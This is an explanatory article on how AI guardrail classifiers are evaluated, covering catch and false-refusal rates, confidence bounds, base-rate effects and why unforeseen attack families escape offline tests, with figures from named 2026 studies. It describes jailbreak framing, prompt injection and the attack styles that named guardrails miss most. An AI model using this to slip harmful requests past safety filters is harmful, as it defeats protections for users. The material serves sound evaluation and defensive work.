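# What a guardrail's measured catch rate guarantees, and why unforeseen attacks still get through

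## What a guardrail does and how its errors are measured

A guardrail is a filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It is often a small, separate language model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe. Before release, the company that runs the AI system usually tests the guardrail on a collection of known attacks and harmless requests, hoping it will block most of the attacks and hardly any of the harmless requests.

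Suppose a user asks a household-advice chatbot, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" Before the question reaches the chatbot, the guardrail scores it between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be harmful. The mention of mixing chemicals raises the score slightly, to 0.31. The operator has set the threshold, the score above which the guardrail blocks text, at 0.5, so the question passes. The chatbot drafts an answer, and a second check scores the draft before the user sees it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains that this output check is needed because an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer. The check can delay the response, because the service may have to hold text back until it finishes.

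Two more users want to know how to gas a neighbour. One asks outright, and the guardrail scores the request 0.97 and blocks it. The other presents it as chemistry homework, and that request scores 0.28 and gets through. The second request is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give what its safeguards should block. Any threshold low enough to stop the homework request would also stop the earlier question about cleaning products, which scored higher. (All three scores are invented.) To block one and allow the other, the operator needs a guardrail that scores the homework request higher than the cleaning question.

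Real guardrails differ in how they classify text. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 of them. One, DuoGuard, calculates a separate probability for each of twelve kinds of risk and counts a text as unsafe if any of them exceeds 0.5. Many of the others output only the word "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator has no threshold to adjust.

### Two kinds of error

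Suppose an operator tests a guardrail on 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests, with these invented results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, called recall or the true positive rate in technical papers, is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocks, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The miss rate (false negative rate) is the share of attacks it lets through, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The false-refusal rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless requests it blocks, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%.

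Each of these rates is calculated from a single row of the table, so none of them depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of blocked requests that really were attacks, does depend on it. Here precision is 160 of 190, or 84%. If traffic contained 10 attacks for every 1,000 harmless requests, the same guardrail would block about 8 attacks and 30 harmless requests, so most of the requests it blocked would be harmless. Many comparisons report F1, which combines catch rate and precision. F1 therefore also depends on how common attacks are and, as Artificial Analysis points out, does not show which kind of error a model makes.

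A catch rate measures only the filter, and an attack the filter misses may still fail because the main model refuses or gives a useless answer. In the experiments in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one set of attacks got harmful material from a model with no safeguards in about 74% of attempts, so roughly a quarter failed even without a filter.

If the operator in the invented test lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, the guardrail might catch 180 attacks instead of 160 and refuse 120 harmless requests instead of 30. That would raise the catch rate to 90% and the false-refusal rate to 12%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for such a pair of rates at one fixed threshold, so a catch rate alone does not specify an operating point.

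Harsh and colleagues published an example of this trade-off, though they describe it in terms of precision rather than false refusals. Qwen Guard, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, sorts text into safe, unsafe and "controversial". The researchers tested it on 79,331 prompts, first letting controversial text through and then blocking it. Blocking it raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 46.75% to 83.97% but lowered precision from 89% to 69%, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. Their figures imply that false refusals rose from about 7% of harmless prompts to about 46%.

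Qwen Guard would presumably refuse far fewer than 46% of everyday requests, because most of the harmless prompts in this test were borderline. They all came from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts, in which an automatic tool had rated each text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The researchers counted everything up to 0.5 as safe, and their counts at other cut-offs show that nearly four in five of these "safe" prompts scored above 0.3.

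### Why a floor needs a ceiling

A filter that refuses every request is useless, but its catch rate is 100%, even on attacks nobody has invented yet, so it will pass any test that includes only attacks.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, PoliteGuard, a classifier that Intel built to detect impoliteness, caught 59% of the harmful prompts, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 33%. By the same calculation as before, PoliteGuard also blocked about 54% of the harmless prompts. Blocking 59% of all prompts at random would catch as many attacks and do only slightly worse on harmless requests. Harsh and colleagues rank their models by catch rate because they consider a miss worse than a false refusal. That may be right for some products, but a model can rise in this ranking just by blocking more prompts of every kind.

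A low false-refusal rate does not by itself show that a guardrail is good, since a filter that blocks nothing would have a rate of zero. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard blocked 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%, while two rival detectors blocked one and three. The paper attributes the rivals' lower figures to more permissive rules, which is a sensible explanation.

So a release rule needs two limits. The catch-rate floor is the lowest catch rate, measured on a named set of attacks, at which a guardrail may be released or kept in use. The refusal ceiling is the highest false-refusal rate the operator accepts, measured on a named set of harmless requests. With a floor of 85% and a ceiling of 5%, the invented guardrail fails at both thresholds because it misses too many attacks at 0.5 and refuses too many harmless requests at 0.3. If no threshold in between meets both limits,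 the operator needs a better guardrail. The right limits depend on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests being more permissive for consumer chat and creative tools, and catching more for clinical tools and child safety, where a single miss can be unacceptable.

The words "on a named set" carry a lot of weight in both definitions.

### Where the test attacks come from

An offline set is a fixed collection of requests, each labelled as an attack or as harmless, used for testing away from real users. The practical reason for testing offline is that calculating a catch rate requires knowing which requests were attacks. Live traffic, the requests that real users send to the deployed system, mostly comes without labels.

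Public benchmarks are the easiest source of test examples. HarmBench has 400 descriptions of harmful behaviour and StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts, and many evaluations reuse them. A second source is past requests that caused trouble or that someone found in old logs and labelled. ToxicChat, for instance, consists of prompts that people typed into the public demonstration of a chatbot called Vicuna, and about 7% of its test prompts are toxic. Operators can add incidents from their own services.

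Testers can expand a small set of attacks by generating synthetic variants. S-Eval, a public collection in English and Chinese, takes harmful prompts from nine risk categories and applies ten attack strategies to each. Operators also collect attacks through red teaming, in which they ask people to defeat the safeguards and keep the attempts that worked.

The harmless half of the set also matters because the refusal ceiling depends on it. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that contain words people associate with dangerous requests, like the question about cleaning products. A guardrail will refuse more of these than of ordinary small talk, so an operator can make the false-refusal rate look better or worse by choosing which kind to test on.

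All four sources of attacks are limited to what people have already thought of or noticed. Somebody wrote each benchmark prompt. Past attacks can be labeled only if somebody noticed them, so any that slipped through unnoticed are missing. A program that generates variants applies the strategies its author listed. Red teamers may well invent new attacks, but these are known once they are in the set, and any attacks the red teamers did not think of during the exercise are left out.

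*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on material built from S-Eval's ten strategies. PolyGuard, one of the strongest, reached an F1 of 84% when it judged the main models' final answers, but only 30% on a strategy that disguises the wording of the request. The test revealed this weakness because S-Eval includes that strategy. Without it, PolyGuard's overall F1 would probably have been slightly higher, and readers would not have seen the weakness. An attack family (a group of attacks that rest on the same idea) that is absent from the test set enters neither the numerator nor the denominator of the catch rate, so a guardrail could miss every attack in that family without changing its score.

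Repairing a guardrail makes the problem harder to see. When a developer fixes the misses found in a test set and runs the test again, the score is bound to rise. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter for the actions of AI agents, which are programs that run commands and use other software on a person's behalf. The filter gave the right verdict on 96.7% of 630 independently built scenarios, but its ruleset had already been patched, so Yang does not present this as a test on unseen material.

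### Catch rates measured in 2026

Published catch rates for current guardrails vary widely, even before anyone tries a new attack. The table lists some from 2026. The false-refusal rates in the first two rows are calculated from the published catch rates and precision.

| Guardrail | Test set | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, 4B | Harsh and colleagues: 79,331 prompts from four public collections | 84.0% | about 46% |
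| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | the same | 24.9% | about 7% |
| PolyGuard, 8B | Wu and colleagues: 1,993 prompts from two public collections | 90.4% | 9.1% |

("B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.) OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught a quarter of the harmful prompts in one study, but that result alone doesn't show that it is a poor guardrail. Wu and colleagues tested the same model at the same size, and it reached an F1 of 87% on their prompts. An F1 that high requires a catch rate of at least about 77%.

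Much of the gap seems to come from what each study counts as harmful. Almost three quarters of the harmful prompts that Harsh and colleagues used came from RealToxicityPrompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 20% of those. It caught 81% of the plainly forbidden requests they took from HarmBench and 83% of those from StrongREJECT. The overall figure of 24.9% is an average over these collections, so a different mix would have changed it. Qwen Guard, which ranked first overall, caught every HarmBench prompt but only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, while several lower-ranked models caught all the StrongREJECT prompts.

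The two studies even report opposite faults in ShieldGemma, a guardrail from Google. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, its two-billion-parameter version looks too lenient, missing 55% of harmful prompts while blocking about 12% of harmless ones. Wu and colleagues list the ShieldGemma models among those that refuse far too much.

Changing the kind of attack has a similar effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations while blocking 9% of harmless cases. The paper also reports results on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. On injections from AgentDojo, a public test bed for agents, Llama Guard 3 caught 54%, with false refusals almost unchanged at 10%. Checking only that false refusals stayed under their ceiling would not have revealed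 the drop in the catch rate. According to the paper, the rate fell because Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly match the rules an agent can break. The 54% is a rough figure because the paper's AgentDojo suites contain only 35 injections in total. The next section calculates how far off an estimate from a small sample can be.

*Benchmarks & Model Cards*, the documentation of a guardrail library from Mozilla.ai, treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, mapping of labels to safe and unsafe, metric, threshold policy and testing software. By that standard, PolyGuard's 90.4% and Qwen Guard's 84.0% are not comparable.

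These tests all used attacks that someone had already collected, many of them from public sets that guardrail developers can read and train on. A later section looks at how far catch rates fall on prompts the models cannot have seen. An operator who sets a floor of 85% and a ceiling of 5% still needs to know what those limits guarantee once the guardrail goes live and people send prompts that are in no collection, and how much of the rest can be learned by watching live traffic.

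## A release test with 600 attacks, worked through

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that sits behind a guardrail. Its release rule sets a catch-rate floor of 95% and a refusal ceiling of 0.2%. The company tests the guardrail on 600 attacks, 100 from each of six attack families, and on 10,000 harmless requests. This is a constructed example with invented results. The guardrail refuses 5 of the harmless requests, or 0.05%, which is well under the ceiling. On the attacks it does as follows:

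| Attack family | Caught | Catch rate | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95.3% |
| B | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95.3% |
| C | 98 of 100 | 98% | 93.8% |
| D | 98 of 100 | 98% | 93.8% |
| E | 98 of 100 | 98% | 93.8% |
| F | 84 of 100 | 84% | 76.7% |
| All six | 576 of 600 | 96% | 94.4% |

The overall catch rate is one point above the floor. The last column gives a more cautious figure for each row. If the company applies its floor to those figures instead, the guardrail fails overall and in four of the six families.

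### A lower bound for the catch rate

The guardrail caught 576 of the 600 attacks, so 96% is its exact catch rate on this test. If its verdicts don't vary from run to run, it will catch the same 576 again. But the company wants to know how the guardrail will do on untested attacks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication, generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

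Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. On this view, the guardrail's true catch rate is the share it would catch of all the attacks the company could have drawn. Testing the same guardrail on another 600 attacks from that population would give a slightly different score, perhaps 94% or 97%.

A lower confidence bound allows for this luck. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, finds the true catch rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. For 576 catches out of 600, the bound is the value of p that solves

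Σ (k = 576 to 600) C(600, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(600, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of 600. Each term is the probability of exactly k catches if the true rate is p, and the sum is the probability of 576 or more. At p = 95% the sum is about 0.15, so a guardrail with a true rate of 95% would score 96% or better in about 15% of such tests. The sum falls to 0.05 at p = 94.4%, which is the bound in the table.

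Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give an equivalent form that is easier to calculate. For x catches in n attacks, the lower bound is a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. For the constructed test, the spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.05, 576, 25) returns this bound. Their version also has an upper limit and splits the permitted error equally between the two ends. A release test can put all 5% at the lower end, because a guardrail that is better than its score is no reason to delay release.

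"95% confidence" means that if the company ran many such tests and calculated a bound from each, at least 95% of the bounds would lie below the true rate. It does not mean that this guardrail has a 95% chance of catching more than 94.4% of attacks, though Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly read confidence intervals that way.

To get the bound up to 95%, the guardrail would have to catch 580 of the 600 attacks, or 96.7%. A good guardrail with a true catch rate of 97% would fail this stricter rule roughly one time in four. The company can reduce that risk with a larger test. The same 96% score on 2,400 attacks would have a lower bound of about 95.3% and would pass.

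Researchers disagree about which formula to use. Miller recommends the standard one based on the central limit theorem, which treats sampling errors as following a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer an interval that Wilson published in 1927, or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson's interval for pass/fail results, after comparisons on synthetic and real data.

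With 600 attacks, the choice of method hardly changes the number of catches required to support a 95% floor: 580 for the exact method, 579 for Wilson's and 578 for the bell-curve formula. The constructed guardrail fails under all three. The exact method still has an advantage for a release rule because its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, whatever the true catch rate. Under the bell-curve formula, a guardrail with a true rate of exactly 95% would pass about 7.5% of the time.

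### Tests with no misses

The bell-curve formula fails when a guardrail catches every attack in a test. It gives an error of zero, so 20 catches out of 20 would appear to prove a catch rate of 100%. Bowyer and colleagues show error bars shrinking to zero in this way on a real benchmark of 20 questions.

The exact bound has a simple form in this case. If the true rate is p, the probability of catching all n attacks is pⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/n):

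| Attacks, all caught | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 59 | 95.05% |
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 300 | 99.0% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% |

So a 95% floor takes at least 59 attacks, and 59 is enough only if the guardrail catches every one. If it misses one, the company needs 93 attacks in total. Adding another nine to the floor, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many attacks, which soon becomes impractical if people have to write them.

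A perfect score also cannot rule out a true catch rate of 100%. A guardrail that catches 59 of 59 attacks may be flawless or may miss nearly one attack in twenty, and the test result would be the same. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same limitation for the rate of harm. When researchers sample a model's answers and find no harmful ones, the exact lower bound on that rate is zero. If harm is rare, getting a bound above zero takes a very large sample.

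### A floor for each family

The guardrail catches an average of 98.4% of attacks in families A to E but only 84 of the 100 in family F, a large difference that the overall score doesn't show. Bad luck is unlikely to explain F's result, because the upper bound on its catch rate, calculated with the same exact one-sided method, is 89.7%, still well below the floor.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse the parts of a large benchmark separately, because results from different tasks do not behave like draws from a single population. The same applies to attack families. The pooled bound of 94.4% applies to a mixture with equal shares of all six families, which the company chose when it built the test. With 200 attacks from family A, none from F and 100 from each of the others, the same guardrail would have scored 98.5%.

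A separate floor for each family avoids this problem but requires more attacks. With only 100 attacks per family, the guardrail must catch at least 99 to have a lower bound above 95%. It caught 98 in each of families C, D and E, so it fails in those three. A guardrail with a true catch rate of 98% in every family would have about a 40% chance of passing in any one family and a 0.4% chance of passing in all six. With 600 attacks per family, its chance of passing in all six would be more than 90%.

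Testing each of the six families at 95% confidence is enough if the company releases only when every family passes. A guardrail that misses too many attacks in one family would then have to pass that family's test by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5% however many other families there are. The company needs stricter bounds if it wants to publish six separate claims and be 95% confident that all of them are true. A simple way to get them is to divide the permitted 5% among the families, so that a family with no misses needs 94 attacks instead of 59.

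### Variants of one template

These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, meaning that for a given true catch rate, whether the guardrail catches one attack doesn't change the chance that it catches another. Attacks in generated test sets often aren't independent. Suppose the 600 attacks are based on only 30 ideas, each written as a template with 20 variants that differ in topic and wording. The guardrail will probably catch most variants of the templates it recognises and miss most variants of the others.

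Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Let r be the correlation between the results for two variants of one template. It is 0 if the variants behave independently and 1 if the guardrail always catches all of them or none. A single result has some variance v, and two results from the same template have covariance rv. The total for m variants therefore has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv · [1 + (m − 1)r]

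The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent attacks. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the effective sample size. With 20 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 600 attacks give about as much information as 57 independent ones. A 96% score on 57 attacks has a lower bound of about 89%, more than five points below the bound in the table.

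Writing more variants of each template barely helps, because with 30 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size can never exceed 60. The company would learn far more from 600 templates with one attack each.

Ordinary benchmarks show correlations similar to 0.5. Miller calculated error bars for three of them with and without allowing for related questions. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9.3, which would imply a correlation of about 0.54 if every passage had the same number of questions. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. The value for attack templates may differ, so the company should estimate it from its own results. It can use Miller's adjustment, which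 measures whether related questions tend to score above or below the average together.

Even the adjusted error bars can be too narrow when the test is small. Bowyer and colleagues simulated groups of related questions and found that both the standard formula and Miller's adjustment were unreliable in small tests. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave reliable intervals at every size. A company with 30 templates should therefore treat its bound as approximate.

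### Choosing the threshold on the test set

So far the company has fixed the threshold before testing. Suppose it now looks at the scores and finds that six of the missed attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.50, just below the threshold, and that none of the 10,000 harmless requests scored in that range. Lowering the threshold to 0.47 would raise the catch rate from 96% to 97% without refusing any more of the harmless requests, and the guardrail would pass with a lower bound above 95%.

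This improvement is partly an accident of the sample. The threshold fits a gap among these harmless requests and a cluster among these attacks. New samples will have gaps and clusters elsewhere, so the lower threshold will probably catch fewer than six extra attacks in 600, and it will refuse some harmless requests. The score is too high because the company used the same attacks to choose the threshold and to judge it.

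In the extreme case, the company could lower the threshold until the guardrail caught exactly 570 of the 600 attacks. The guardrail would then score 95% however good or bad it was, so reaching the floor would no longer be evidence that it works well. At that threshold, its true catch rate on new attacks from the same families would be below 95% about half the time. The average would be only slightly lower, at 94.8%, because chance can inflate the score only a little when a single threshold is adjusted on 600 attacks.

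The more settings a company compares, the more likely one is to score well by luck. Suppose it tries ten versions of a guardrail, all with a true catch rate of 95%, and keeps the best. If their results were independent, at least one would score 96% or more in about 80% of cases, and at least one would pass the stricter rule of 580 catches in about 28%. Versions tested on the same attacks tend to succeed and fail together, so the real effect would be smaller. It would still be largest where developers try the most settings, for example when they choose a separate threshold for each category of harm.

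The company can fix this by choosing the threshold on one set of attacks and running the release test once, on a different set. The two sets should not share templates, or the company will have tuned the guardrail on near copies of the test attacks.

### Rerunning the test to detect a slip

A test set that developers have tuned on is still useful for checking whether the guardrail's catch rate on those attacks has fallen. After release, a company may retrain the classifier, shorten its instructions to save money or move it to new software, and any of these changes can make the guardrail miss attacks it used to catch. Running the old attacks again will reveal this. It doesn't matter here that the original score was inflated, because the company is comparing the guardrail with its own past performance.

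The overall floor can miss a drop in one attack family. Suppose an update reduces catches in family A from 99 to 93 and leaves the other families unchanged. The total falls from 576 to 570, which is still 95%, so the guardrail passes. A floor for family A, set near its last score, would have flagged the drop.

Comparing the results attack by attack is more sensitive still. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for two models that have answered the same questions. Here, six attacks went from caught to missed and none went from missed to caught. If the update had made no difference to family A, each changed result would have been equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all six getting worse would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. If all six come from one template, the evidence for a general decline in family A is much weaker, though the company has still found a specific fault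 it can repair.

If the score holds steady, the company knows the guardrail still catches the test attacks at about the same rate. The live catch rate may still have fallen, because attackers can switch to methods that the fixed test set doesn't include.

### From the test to live traffic

The live catch rate depends on what attackers send. Let w₁ to w₆ be the shares of live attacks that belong to families A to F, and let c₁ to c₆ be the guardrail's catch rates in those families. Let u be the share that belongs to families missing from the test, and cᵤ the catch rate on these. Every live attack belongs to one of these groups, so the shares add up to 1. The guardrail blocks a fraction wᵢcᵢ of all live attacks by catching attacks from family i, and adding up these fractions gives

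live catch rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + u·cᵤ

In the release test, each of the six families has a share of one sixth and u is zero, which gives a catch rate of 96%. Live traffic can differ from the test without containing any new kinds of attack. If half of all live attacks came from family F and the other families shared the rest equally, the live rate would be 91.2%. The rate falls below 95% once family F makes up about 24% of attacks, compared with 17% in the test. Attackers have a reason to use family F more, since it works for them about eight times as often as family C.

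For new families, suppose the known attacks keep the same mix as in the test. The formula then becomes 0.96 × (1 − u) + u·cᵤ. With a new family that the guardrail catches 30% of the time, the results are:

| Share of the new family in live attacks | Live catch rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% |
| 1.5% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 50% | 63.0% |

A share of 1.5% is enough to use up the margin above the floor. The test measures neither the new family's share, u, nor the catch rate on it, cᵤ. With 60,000 attacks from the six known families, the company would know the 96% very precisely but still have no figure for u or cᵤ. A confidence bound accounts for random sampling error within a population. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes test accuracy as an estimate of expected performance on "more items of the same kind", so that estimate doesn't cover a new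 attack family.

If the company knew the share of new attacks but not the guardrail's catch rate on them, it could still calculate limits for the live rate. With a 10% share of new attacks, the live rate must lie between 86.4%, if the guardrail misses all of them, and 96.4%, if it catches all of them. With a 50% share, the limits are 48% and 98%. To learn the share, the company would have to find attacks that the guardrail missed in unlabeled traffic, which a later section on estimating misses covers. The share is also unlikely to stay fixed, because attackers who discover that a new method works will use it more and tell others.

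People care about how many attackers succeed, but the formula counts attacks. An attacker who can retry after every block needs only one attempt to get through, so the live catch rate understates the danger from persistent attackers. A later section on repeated attempts explains this.

### When attacks are rare

The guardrail's false-refusal rate was only 0.05%. It blocked 581 requests in the release test, and 576 of those were attacks, a precision of 99%. But the company built the test with 600 attacks for every 10,000 harmless requests, and attacks may be much rarer in real traffic.

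Suppose the deployed chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is an attack. Suppose also, generously, that the guardrail keeps its 96% catch rate:

| | Requests per day | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 960 | 40 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,000 | about 5,000 | about 9,994,000 |

The guardrail blocks about 5,960 requests a day, and 960 of them, or 16%, are attacks. Precision has fallen from 99% to 16% only because harmless requests now outnumber attacks by about 10,000 to one.

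People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through an example for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In the example, a network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could falsely flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to them.

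He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does. The same is true of the constructed guardrail. Raising its catch rate from 96% to 100% would raise the share of correct blocks only from 16% to 17%, while halving its false-refusal rate would raise that share to 28%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the guardrail would have to refuse fewer than one harmless request in 10,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, and only a few got as low as one in 1,000.

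The comparison with intrusion detection is limited because an intrusion alarm takes up a security officer's time, whereas a guardrail blocks a request automatically. If the company only refuses the blocked requests, it may find 5,000 mistaken refusals a day acceptable, since they affect one harmless request in 2,000. If it also suspends accounts after a block, about five in six suspensions will be mistakes. If it collects blocked requests as examples of attacks for the next test set, most will be harmless, so somebody will have to check the labels.

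The estimate of 5,000 is uncertain. Five refusals in 10,000 requests give an upper confidence bound of about 0.105%, or roughly 10,500 false refusals a day. The guardrail could make about 20,000 a day and still meet the release rule's 0.2% ceiling, but fewer than 5% of its blocks would then be correct.

### What the floor and the ceiling guarantee

The company could apply its two limits to the raw scores or to the confidence bounds, and the guarantees differ. The guarantees based on confidence bounds hold only if the company drew its test requests independently, nobody used those requests to train or tune the guardrail, and the company deploys the same version at the same threshold it tested.

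| Release rule | What a pass guarantees | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 95% (570 of 600 caught) | The guardrail caught at least 570 attacks | These 600 attacks |
| Overall lower bound of at least 95% (580 of 600) | A guardrail with a true catch rate of 95% or less passes at most one such test in 20 | New attacks from the same six families, in equal shares |
| Lower bound of at least 95% in every family (99 of 100 in each) | A guardrail with a true rate of 95% or less in any family passes at most one such test in 20 | New attacks from the same six families, in any mix |
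| False-refusal score of at most 0.2% (20 of 10,000 refused) | The guardrail refused at most 20 requests | These 10,000 harmless requests |
| False-refusal upper bound of at most 0.2% (12 of 10,000) | A guardrail with a true false-refusal rate of 0.2% or more passes at most one such test in 20 | New harmless requests of the same kinds, in the same mix |

The constructed guardrail passes the first rule and both refusal rules but fails the two rules that set a lower bound on the catch rate.

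None of the floors guarantees a catch rate above zero for attacks from a family outside the test. If a guardrail's true catch rate is at least 95% in every tested family and new families make up a share u of live attacks, its live catch rate is at least 0.95 × (1 − u). That is 85.5% if a tenth of live attacks come from new families and 47.5% if half do. The ceiling limits false refusals to about 20,000 a day at this volume if live harmless requests resemble the tested ones, but it sets no minimum for precision.

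## Guardrail models tested on public prompts and on unseen ones

The release test gave no value for cᵤ, the catch rate on attack families missing from the test set. One way to get an idea of it is to test guardrails on prompts that their developers could not have trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten publicly available guardrail models and 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. He took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversation, and wrote the other 145 for the study. Each model classified each prompt once. The table shows the share of prompts that five of the models classified correctly:

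| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Young gives both scores for nine of the ten models. Among those nine, Qwen3Guard ranks first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones, while LlamaGuard-3-1B rises from sixth to first.

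### Accuracy and catch rate

These scores count harmless prompts that a model correctly let through as well as harmful ones it blocked, so they are not catch rates. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that blocked nothing would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Its score would drop by 31 points even though its catch rate was zero on both sets.

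Young's other figures are enough to estimate the catch rates. Qwen3Guard caught 82% of all the attacks and classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Up to 10 of those 49 may have been harmless prompts, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new attacks, or 29% to 36%. Given its 82% overall rate, it caught about 90% of the public attacks, so its catch rate was at least 53 points lower on the new ones.

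By the same calculation, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half the attacks in each set, and its catch rate may not have fallen at all. Young argues that the ability to generalise should be the main measure of a guardrail, and he names this model as the best at it. But a small gap between the two catch rates is a poor guide by itself, since a filter that blocked half of all requests at random would have one too. The model also handled a third of the harmless prompts wrongly.

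In 11% of cases, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful material it should have blocked. Young also reports that the model explicitly allowed only 12.5% of attacks, which suggests that more than a third of its responses to attacks contained no verdict his software could read. If an operator's software blocked every request without a clear verdict, the catch rate would be much higher than 50%.

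Young estimates a margin of error of 8.2 points either way for the 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than that, but the three best scores on the new prompts, from 46.9% to 51.0%, are too close to rank. The true margin is probably larger, because more than half of the new prompts belong to two categories and so are not independent. Young also acknowledges that his prompts may favour styles of attack he expected to work, and another author's prompts could produce a different ranking.

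### Familiar prompts or harder ones

The fall has two obvious explanations. The models' training data may have included the public prompts or close copies of them (contamination), in which case the 91.0% partly reflects memorization. Or the new attacks may be harder. The public prompts mostly ask outright for something harmful or use well-known jailbreak templates, whereas Young's tend to place the request in a plausible professional setting and avoid alarming words. A guardrail trained on neither set would probably still do worse on Young's prompts.

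Young's design can't separate these explanations, because his prompts differ from the public ones in both novelty and style. He suspects contamination but says he can't prove it. A third set of newly written attacks that are as blunt as the public ones would help. If memorization explains the high scores on the public prompts, the models should do badly on this set too.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, built something close to it, a test of harmful requests that contains only unambiguous cases. Of its 1,100 harmful prompts, about 420 come from existing collections, and the researchers wrote or generated the other 680. Qwen3Guard-8B, which did so badly on Young's prompts, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and blocked none of the 300 harmless ones. Even if it caught every prompt from the existing collections, it must also have caught about 92% of the new ones.

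So new wording alone does not defeat this model, and something other than memorised prompts probably caused most of the fall in Young's test. The comparison is inexact because Waibl and colleagues counted the model's "controversial" verdicts as blocks, which raises its catch rate. Contamination may also still have inflated the 91.0% somewhat.

Some of the fall may come from disagreement about what counts as an attack. In one of Young's published examples, the user asks which household chemicals people should never mix, much like the cleaning question that the operator in the first section wanted to allow. The example belongs to a category of ten borderline prompts, and the category's error rates imply that Young labelled at least nine of them as attacks. In other examples, the user asks a shop for a refund after the return period has ended. Young's annotators agreed closely with one another,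 but the guardrails' developers may have used different rules.

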